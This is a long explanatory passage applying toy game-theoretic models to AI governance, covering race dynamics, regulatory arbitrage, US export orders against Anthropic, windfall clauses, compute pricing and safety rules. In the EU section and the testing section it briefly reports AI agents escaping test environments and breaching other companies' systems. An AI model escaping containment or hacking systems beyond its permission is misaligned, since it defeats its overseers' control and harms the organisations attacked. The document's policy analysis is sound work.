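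Governments also compete for the industry itself. Suppose two governments each gain 4 by regulating, but if only one regulates, it loses business worth 5 to the other. A government that regulates alone gets −1, and one that refuses while its rival regulates gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by refusing whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 instead of 4. If the business were worth only 3, each government would do better by regulating whatever the other did.

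Companies benefit when governments believe that regulation would drive away a lot of business. Lancieri and colleagues note that technology firms cited the innovation race when pressing California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. Such warnings may be true, so they don't prove regulatory capture. A regulator has to estimate how much business would leave, but the companies know more about that than it does.

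### Four international outcomes

When many governments play this game, the result depends on how much their preferences differ and how much firms save by selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
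| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Review of international mergers |
| One country's rules spread | Firms adopt a strict rule everywhere, and other governments don't object | USB-C chargers on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

The third outcome is known as the Brussels effect, because the rules have often come from the EU. Suppose following a European rule worldwide would cost a firm 3, making a separate European version would cost 5, and selling in Europe is worth 10. The firm follows the rule everywhere. If a separate version costs only 2, the firm makes one for Europe and the rule doesn't spread. In that case, if selling in Europe is worth less than 2, the firm withdraws.

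Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation among allies. They argue that governments care too much about AI to let a foreign regulator set the rules, but that separate national models would be worse and more expensive, which gives friendly countries a reason to align their regulation. This is plausible, but the game doesn't prove it, because the conclusion follows from their judgement of how much governments value control. They acknowledge that a broad consensus on AI as a threat to humanity could lead to international safeguards like those for nuclear weapons.

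### Relying on a firm that knows more

The regulator in the tree can see whether the firm complies. When a regulator can't, economists model the situation as a principal-agent problem. The government (the principal) relies on a firm (the agent) that has different goals and knows things the government doesn't. The firm may know that its model is dangerous (hidden information), or it may test less carefully than it says (hidden action).

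Suppose a firm discovers that its new model is dangerous. If it tells the government, it has to delay the release, at a cost of 5. If it stays silent, the government finds out anyway with probability d and imposes a penalty F. The firm reports the danger only if

d × F > 5.

If the government has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the penalty must be above 50. If its own tests raise the chance to 50 per cent, a penalty above 10 is enough.

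The penalty needed to deter silence also depends on how the government treats a firm that reports a danger. If the government responds by forcing the model off the market, which costs the firm 20, the penalty has to be four times as large. The government could promise leniency, but it might well break the promise once it knew about the danger. This is a version of the commitment problem that can lead states to war.

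*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that AI has made governments unusually dependent on private developers. The early commercial internet ran on publicly designed protocols, which gave governments ways to influence how it worked. But a handful of private laboratories built the leading AI models within their own frameworks. Outside evaluators such as METR can reduce this dependence if the government can trust them and the company can't decide what they report.

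### Bargaining at home and abroad

A leader negotiating with a foreign government also has to satisfy people at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. A deal has to fall within both countries' "win-sets", the agreements that each side could get accepted at home.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing the burden of slowing AI development. The American president would accept up to 70 per cent of it, and China's leaders up to 60 per cent, so any American share from 40 to 70 per cent would satisfy both. If Congress and the companies would block an American share above 55 per cent, the range shrinks to 40 to 55 per cent. This helps the American negotiators, who can truthfully say that they can't offer more. But if China's leaders also faced opposition at home to any share above 40 per cent, the United States would have to accept at least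 60 per cent, and there would be no deal, even though the president and China's leaders wanted one.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. This deal fits within narrow win-sets because it requires almost nothing of domestic groups. Amodei and rival chief executives backed a slowdown that month, which weakened one possible source of American opposition to a larger deal. But Trump opposed slowing down, so the obstacle may be the leader himself. The model is also harder to apply to China, where outsiders can see little of the bargaining inside the government.

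### The American order of June 2026

The US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 tests all of these models. Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new AI models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version. It invited developers to give the government access to advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains.

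Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down worldwide (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Lawfare calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. About two weeks later the department let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

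Leung's model explains why the government used export controls, but her doubts about their effectiveness apply less well here. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could keep using it, whereas Anthropic's customers reach its models through its own servers, so one order could cut them all off. The longer-term effect may still resemble that of the 1990s, when foreign buyers chose foreign encryption. Axios reports that foreign customers could take the episode as a warning not to depend on American AI.

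On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). No law required this, but the regulatory game helps to explain it. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would be worse. The firm in the tree similarly complies to avoid an extended rule. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

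The game fits the June order less well, because in the game the firm knows the rule before it chooses. The government never published the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. A company could hardly have planned for the order's scope either, because the order stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

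The government did not behave like a single player with a plan either. It ruled out licensing and then imposed something close to it ten days later, which a single player would do only if it had learned something important in between. It may have done so. Alternatively, the White House and the Commerce Department may have wanted different things, or officials may have been punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, as some observers quoted by Newstex suspected. All three explanations predict the same order, so we can't use these models to tell which is right. The episode also doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture. Lancieri and colleagues had described Trump's AI order of January 2025 as a turn towards the industry's interests, but the same administration then shut down two of the industry's best products.

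The voluntary tests are an attempt to deal with the principal-agent problem. In August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the administration settled the details of tests that measure how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Such tests could reduce the government's reliance on what companies choose to tell it, though only about hacking. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials had still not published the framework. Voters are principals too, with the government as their agent, and without it they can't judge whether the government is testing the right things.

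### Chips abroad and the EU's new powers

American chip controls have closely followed the three steps of the regulatory game. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese laboratories got round this by using Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Unlike in the tree, the customers evaded the original rule, while much of the burden of the new one falls on data centre owners in third countries. The governments of those countries may want the business, but the two-player tree does not include them.

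Xiao uses a game model of sanctions to explain when governments take such steps. In the model, a state often acts when it is about to lose its leverage, rather than when its leverage is greatest. If China will soon be able to make its own advanced chips, a threat to withhold American ones will soon be worthless, so Washington has a reason to use it now. Xiao explains the original chip controls this way, and the same reasoning could explain their extension. But controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, so each side's precautions can hasten what the other fears, as in the security dilemma.

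The EU wrote its AI Act so that it can apply to providers anywhere in the world whose systems affect the EU market. This removes the simplest form of regulatory arbitrage, relocating to another jurisdiction, but Lancieri and colleagues point to another that may remain. The Act requires developers to respect EU copyright law, but that law may not cover training done outside the EU, so a company could train its models elsewhere. Companies can also withhold their products, as Apple and Meta both did with new AI models in Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

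Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If that company would save €150 million by ignoring the rules, it should comply when it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above 25 per cent. The new powers make evasion less attractive, but they do not discourage a company from leaving the EU, and one that expects strict enforcement may leave sooner.

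The game is also too simple in giving each government control over its own market. European customers lost Fable 5 because of the June order from Washington, and no European rule could have kept it available. A developer's home country can cut off customers everywhere else, and the EU lacks that power over American companies however large its market is.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could avoid the Act without moving abroad by keeping a dangerous system in its own laboratory, and the Act's worldwide reach would not prevent this.

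## Taxes, profit-sharing and safety rules

To add a policy to a toy model, the modeller changes a payoff, a cost or the list of available actions. A tax on deployment lowers a payoff, a subsidy for computing power lowers a cost, and a minimum safety standard removes some actions. The modeller then solves the game again, because developers will respond to the policy and to each other.

A tax can work well in theory. In Tan's example, a state deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, although it expects to lose by deploying unless AGI is worth 37.5. A Pigouvian tax would charge whoever deploys for the expected harm to its rival, which is 20 (a 20 per cent chance of losing 100). Adding this to the deployment cost of 10 raises the first threshold to (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5, the same as the second. But nobody can tax the United States or China. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*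 (2026) therefore proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to speed up safety research, though the state that expects to deploy first would still have to agree to pay.

Other policies lose some of their effect when developers respond. In Gan's model of a three-lab race, a rule that raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs respond by raising their capability share from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows, which is another example of risk compensation. With the same safety share and a joint limit on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

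Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk but would not slow the race.

### Sharing the winnings

Under a windfall clause, firms promise to give a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 as a way to share wealth. Bova and colleagues used the 2013 race model to study whether the clause would also make a race safer. When capabilities are public in that model, a leader ahead by d chooses a safety level of d/e, where e is enmity.

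Let t be the share of profits that firms pledge. Let g be how bad a firm considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the AI is safe, the payoffs are

winner: 1 − tg
loser: 1 − tg − (1 − t)e.

The pledge shrinks the gap between winning and losing from e to (1 − t)e. Measured against what the winner now gets, the effective enmity is

e(1 − t)/(1 − tg).

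Suppose that e is 0.5, g is 0.3 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The payoffs below allow for the chance of disaster:

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Chance that the AI is safe | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader doubles its payoff by pledging to give away two thirds of its profits, because its rival then has little reason to overtake it by cutting corners on safety. Pledging more than 68 per cent costs the leader money without making the AI any safer.

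Firms could also sign before they know who is ahead. If they pledge everything, the AI is certain to be safe and each firm gets 1 − g. They should sign if that is more than they expect from racing, so the clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. With two firms, e = 0.5 and a capability range of µ = 2, each firm expects 0.58 from racing and signs if g is below 0.42. With five firms, each expects only 0.33 and signs if g is below 0.67, even if it would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

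To stop firms from waiting for others to go first, the clause would take effect only if every competitor signed. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, but in their model this is true only of dangerous races, not mild ones. If g is 0.3 and firms have pledged everything, the winner gets 0.7. A leader would rather cancel the clause if its lead is big enough to give it more than 0.7 without it. In the two-firm race above, the chance of such a lead is 68 per cent. With e = 1 and µ = 1, it is 9 per cent. The winner might also be powerful enough to defy the courts and refuse to pay, even if it had signed willingly.

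### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing power affects safety. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

Three numbers matter. Safety rises with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, and performance does so at a rate β. The third number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

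2^(α − θβ).

The odds of avoiding disaster improve if θ is below α/β and worsen if it is above. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. A developer that starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster then has a 91 per cent chance after the doubling if θ is 0.5, but an 86 per cent chance if θ is 2.

This calculation ignores that developers might also change how they divide their computing power. But when Jensen and colleagues solved the game by computer for identical developers, they found the same dividing line. Cheaper computing for everyone makes the race safer if θ is below the line and more dangerous if θ is above it. By symmetry, a small price change for just one of two identical developers moves the risk in the same direction as a change for both. An export control that makes chips slightly more expensive for one side therefore reduces the risk only if θ is above the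 line, and nobody has measured θ for advanced AI.

A very large subsidy to a single developer pushes the chance of disaster toward zero for any value of θ, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can win while being careful. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster because the rivals are still in the race. The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a company earned more from a better system, it would spend part of the subsidy on performance.

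Jensen and colleagues consider which of two developers a government should help if it can afford only a moderate subsidy. One developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price for the developer that receives it. When θ is very high, it is best to help neither. When θ is moderately high, it is best to help the more productive developer, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on it to cut corners. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better than helping the more productive one.

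Helping the more careful developer works reliably only if the two developers disagree greatly about how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful developer is more careful because it would lose more from a disaster, helping its careless rival is often better, because the rival races less hard once it is ahead and the careful developer does not cut safety much to keep up. These findings come from testing many combinations of parameter values, not from proofs.

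### Rewarding the careful or punishing the careless

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) return to their model of developers who copy whoever earns more. They look for ways to stop unsafe play from spreading when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

The new version lets safe developers punish unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. A punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities. A rewarder gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge.

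Suppose that punishment costs the punisher as much speed as it costs the target. As before, a safe developer has a speed of 1 and needs 100 rounds to finish, and an unsafe one has a speed of 1.5:

| Speed that each loses | Rounds an unsafe developer needs | Punishers do better if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 132 | 67% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.5 or more | never finishes | 33% |

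In the third row, the punisher stops its own progress completely and the unsafe rival still wins. But the rival takes three times as long to win, so its earnings per round fall by two thirds. Strong punishment can therefore work even when it is very wasteful.

Punishment can hold back useful innovation when it slows the target a lot and the punisher very little. If a punisher gives up only 0.1 of its speed to slow an unsafe rival by 1, it wins the race and earns more than an unsafe developer at any level of risk. Unsafe play then becomes less common even where the risk is so low that all developers would earn more by taking it.

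Rewards avoid this problem. If a rewarder gives up 0.5 of its speed to make a safe rival faster by 1, rewarders do better than unsafe developers when the risk is above 67 per cent, rather than above 78 per cent. But safe developers who accept help and give none do even better, so rewarders stay rare. Rewards usually reduce unsafe play less than punishment does, but they don't discourage risk-taking where the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and punishment when it is known to be high.

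This advice is again based only on the developers' earnings, not on harm to the public. Speed itself is also harmless in this model, whereas in Gan's model a reward that made a careful lab faster would add to everyone's risk.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Companies often adapt a general AI model to a particular use, such as medical screening, so a regulator has to decide which firm to hold responsible. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

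In their simplest example, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals its level of safety. The developer adds some safety, then the adapter adds more, and each pays the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, a rule can backfire as follows:

1. Without a rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.
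2. The regulator requires the adapter to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49.
3. The developer moves first, and it can see that the adapter must now reach 0.49 even without any help. The adapter would still make a tiny profit, so it would not leave the market.
4. The developer adds nothing and saves the money. The adapter does all the work and stops at 0.49.

Other minimum levels have different effects:

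| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 for the adapter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the adapter | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
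| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing as much as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the firms split the revenue, some weak rule lowers safety, as long as each firm gets a share.

The rule in the last row of the table leaves both firms better off than no rule. They could have agreed privately to do this much, but the adapter moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. A rule that binds both firms makes the promise credible, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

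*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds instead that a minimum standard for either side never lowers safety in its model of one AI provider and several competing customers. The paper attributes the difference to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use and to the lack of competition in their model. The timing of payment probably matters too. In the backfiring model, the firms agree on their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer earns nothing extra by saving the adapter money. In the other model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A strict rule makes a safe model more valuable to customers, and the provider can charge for that. Regulators should therefore worry most about backfiring where developers sell on terms fixed long in advance. In the model with competing customers, very strict rules can still drive the provider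 out of the market. That model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

### What a regulator would need

The four policies make different demands:

| Policy | What the regulator must know | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | How firms value the causes that would get the money | Bind every serious rival and make a very powerful winner pay |
| Computing prices | Whether extra computing power helps safety or performance more, and how developers differ | Charge developers different prices |
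| Rewards and punishments | How high the risk is | See how each developer behaves and change its speed |
| Safety standards | How safe products would be without a rule | Measure safety and hold both firms responsible |

A regulator's ignorance matters least for the windfall clause, since firms decide for themselves whether to sign. It matters most for policies that change the price of computing power, because a regulator that is wrong about θ will move safety in the wrong direction. Jensen and colleagues assume that the regulator knows everything about the developers, but even then it cannot make them use cheap computing power for safety.

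Poor detection can make a weak safety rule worse. If the minimum safety level is 0.49, the adapter could add only 0.25 and earn about 0.06 more than by complying. A fine of 0.2 prevents this only if the chance of being caught is at least 29 per cent. If the developer relies on the rule and adds no safety, and the adapter then cheats, the final product has safety of 0.25, half the level without regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developers repeatedly, and likewise finds that weak enforcement can let unsafe development persist or even dominate.

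The effects of all four policies depend on whether they apply across borders, even if no company moves to escape them. In the windfall example with a 50 per cent pledge, the chance that the AI is safe is 68 per cent if both firms are bound, but 50 per cent if only the leader is, because a rival that could keep all its winnings has more reason to overtake. Partial coverage does even less in Gan's model. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it falls to 6 per cent if all three slow down.

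A country whose companies adapt foreign AI models may be able to regulate only those companies, and regulating only them can backfire. It could set the standard above the level that products would reach anyway, but in the example the adapter's profit is already zero at a standard of 0.6. The country could lose its own firms while the foreign developer earned more than before.

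## What a toy model can establish and where it misleads

Models of the same policy can give different results. A weak safety rule makes products less safe in the model by Laufer and colleagues but not in a similar model with competing customers. Sceptics can object that a modeller can get any answer by choosing suitable assumptions. The best reply is that comparing the two models shows where to look for the cause of the difference, which here is probably whether the firms agree on payment before or after the developer does its work. That is a reason to compare models, but not to believe any one of them.

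### What could happen and what does happen

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2000 that a theoretical model describes an imaginary world built by the modeller. The results are mathematically certain within that world, but applying them to the real world takes an inductive inference, which extends a pattern to a new case and may turn out wrong. *Sugden on Economic Models* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2018) explains that Sugden bases this inference on a significant similarity between the two worlds. According to his test of credibility, quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, a model's assumptions must fit with one another and with what we know about causes in the real world.

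AI race models plausibly describe a company that shortens its testing when a rival is close behind. Most of the two-by-two payoff tables also assume that a government knows its rival's payoffs exactly, which is much less credible.

Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish between toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory and toy models that stand alone. A physicist can model the Earth's orbit as if the Sun and the Earth were the only bodies in space. The model can still explain why the real orbit is roughly an ellipse, because it rests on Newton's well-tested laws. Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-actually" understanding.

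Schelling's model of segregation, which has no such theory behind it, shows how a city could become segregated even though its residents would prefer a mixed one. This is "how-possibly" understanding, and it doesn't show that Chicago became segregated in this way. Chicago's residents never started out scattered at random, and the model leaves out income and education.

The AI race models are closer to Schelling's model than to the physicist's. They use game theory to work out what players with given goals would do, but game theory is not a confirmed theory of how governments choose. Participants in the race experiments responded to payoffs far less than the theory predicts.

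A how-possibly result can still settle some arguments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is free of contradictions, companies that care only about profit slow down without a government making them. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that such companies could never do so. It gives little support to the claim that today's AI companies will slow down until there is evidence that the risk to profits is high enough and that the companies can see each other's progress.

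### Rigour without evidence

In 1999 the political scientist Stephen Walt attacked formal models in security studies in a well-known article, "Rigor or Rigor Mortis?". He judged theories by whether they were consistent, original and supported by evidence. He argued that formal theorists did well on consistency but often restated familiar ideas in mathematics and seldom tested them carefully.

Several formal theorists replied in the same journal later that year. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that consistency has to come first, because an inconsistent theory can make contradictory predictions, and then no evidence counts against it. Robert Powell, whose model of the commitment problem appeared earlier, argued that a formal model makes it easier to trace a conclusion back to its assumptions. Frank Zagare, who had long criticised the classical theory of nuclear deterrence as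 inconsistent, also defended logical rigour.

Walt's complaint about originality is half right for AI race models. Jervis explained in 1978, with very little mathematics, how distrust can wreck cooperation that everyone wants. But few people would have guessed without a calculation that making a dangerous system slightly safer could double the total risk, as it does in the example based on Stafford and colleagues' model. Nor would they have guessed that the 2013 warning about sharing information no longer holds when rivals fear disaster much more than defeat.

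Walt's complaint about evidence is stronger for AI than it was for war. Scholars of war can test a model on two centuries of conflicts, whereas nobody has yet seen a race to AGI end. Modellers use historical cases such as the missile race instead, but these provide little evidence about safety. The formal theorists' replies explain why a model can be worth having before anyone has tested it, but they don't make the model any more likely to be true.

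### When the details decide

In notes he called tentative, Max Daniel, a researcher who has written about AI governance, doubted that race models help much with real policy. He argued that nearly everything will depend on the specifics of a situation, and that people deal with those using instinct or general skills, not anything they learned from a race model. As a first test, he suggested that if theoretical research were useful, we would hear more stories of politicians and chief executives who succeeded because of an academic idea. He ranked experience of business strategy at a tobacco company above academic game theory as preparation for AI policy, though he added that this was probably too pessimistic.

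Daniel also considered a counterexample, the sale of telecommunication licences. Economists had developed an abstract theory of auctions, mostly without working for governments or telephone companies. In 1994 the United States began auctioning radio frequencies in a format that economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson had helped design. Governments around the world copied it, and Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics.

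The history of these auctions also supports Daniel's point about specifics. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by a textbook method in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. One company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, because the next bid was that low. The theory was sound, but the officials who applied it had set no minimum price, a detail that mattered when there were few bidders.

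Auctions also suit theory unusually well. The government writes the rules, so the real situation can closely match the model. The bidders mostly want profit, and each sale provides data for improving the next one. Nobody writes the rules of a race between the United States and China, but people do write them for some parts of AI governance, such as when an inspector may enter a data centre, what an evaluator may publish and when a windfall clause takes effect. If auction theory is a guide, toy models should help most with designing such rules and least with predicting what a president will do in a crisis. Daniel guessed that AI governance needs very little novel theory, though he said he had a poor grasp of the question.

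### How much is winning worth?

Many of the results depend on the size of the winner's advantage, which nobody has measured. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, doubling this advantage doubles how harmful a disaster must be to remove the temptation to race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin lists a permanent advantage for the winner among the premises of American strategy and argues that key parts of that account need closer examination.

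How long the lead lasts can matter more than how big it is at first. Suppose being first is initially worth 1 a year, and a country discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The total benefit is worth about 6.7 if it shrinks by 10 per cent a year, and 100 if it grows by 4 per cent a year. If the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the level of harm that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game in the RAND model is 1.3 in the first case and 20 in the second.

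Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, offers a way to tell a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The leader has better AI technology and also uses AI more widely in its economy. Each lead fades as the follower copies and catches up, but each also feeds the other. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. As long as neither side is short of hardware, the leads reinforce themselves if

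βρ > ab.

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and a and b are the rates at which the two leads would fade on their own.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.2, so that either lead alone would halve in about three and a half years. The table shows what happens to a leader that starts out twice as far along as the follower in both respects:

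| Strength of each feedback (β and ρ) | Leader's ratio to the follower after seven years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 to 1 |

A modest change in two numbers that nobody has measured turns a vanishing lead into a growing one. A lead can also last for two other reasons. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, any technology lead grows by itself, however weak the other feedbacks are. If hardware is scarce, the leader may be able to spend its extra income on more of it, so that the shortage protects its position.

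Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The gap widened in about 79 per cent of them, and in about half the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead changes on its own uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive rate makes the gap widen, so this range guaranteed a widening gap in about five eighths of the runs. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which a technology lead faded on its own, only 82 produced a hundredfold income gap.

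The two kinds of lead call for different policies. In one test, the follower's side waited until the leader had five times the follower's income, then imposed strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached the hundredfold gap, the restrictions prevented it in 93 per cent of runs where the technology lead faded on its own, but in only 12 per cent of runs where that lead grew.

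Better data could narrow the ranges. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly AI spreads through the economy, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much models improve because people use them. Companies could measure that improvement by training otherwise identical models with and without their customers' data. Sytsma has no evidence for β or ρ and lets each take any value from 0 to 1.

How quickly a technology lead fades is easier to study, because researchers can compare leading models with their followers. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) reports that openly available models consistently close the gap to the best ones within months. According to a Lowy Institute article, Chinese laboratories could follow closely even if American ones reached superintelligence, unless the advantage was immediately decisive. But a lag in months is a poor measure of a lead. A laboratory that is six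 months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but four times as capable if it doubles every three months.

Even with perfect data on these feedbacks, we could measure only part of the winner's advantage. Sytsma models income and does not address whether a richer country could dominate a poorer one that has nuclear weapons. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, that nobody loses control of it, and that the feedbacks stay equally strong however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

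### Does calling it a race create one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both a real race and talk of one could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They suggested looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the story of a US–China race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling.

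The RAND model shows when this could happen. With a disaster cost of 3, a country holds back if it thinks there is more than a 53 per cent chance that its rival will too. Suppose it starts at 60 per cent, and a year of speeches about the race lowers this to 50. It now accelerates, its rival sees this and accelerates as well, and the speeches seem to have been right. With a disaster cost of 1, the country would have accelerated anyway, so the speeches make no difference. The charge therefore depends on the states being in a coordination game, and someone who is sure they are in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to accept it.

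There is good evidence that people use the race story to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

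Evidence that the story changes what China does is much weaker. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is how a self-fulfilling story would work, but the evidence is a single secondhand remark.

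The race story may be true even if the people who tell it profit from it. If China were racing in secret, countries that never discussed the possibility would be unprepared. That is a good reason to discuss it, but not to present it as fact. Modellers can also avoid assuming from the start that every country is racing. The RAND model assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, so it can't represent a country that isn't trying to. Adding a third option, such as spreading existing AI through the economy, would let the model show when a state prefers not to compete for AGI.

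### Are the leading states racing towards AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development and reach AGI before others. A state that did this would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors.

China's published plans don't fit the definition well. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A national AGI project would need central control of computing power, and the government has made no concerted effort to establish it. Zhipu, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In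 The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near.

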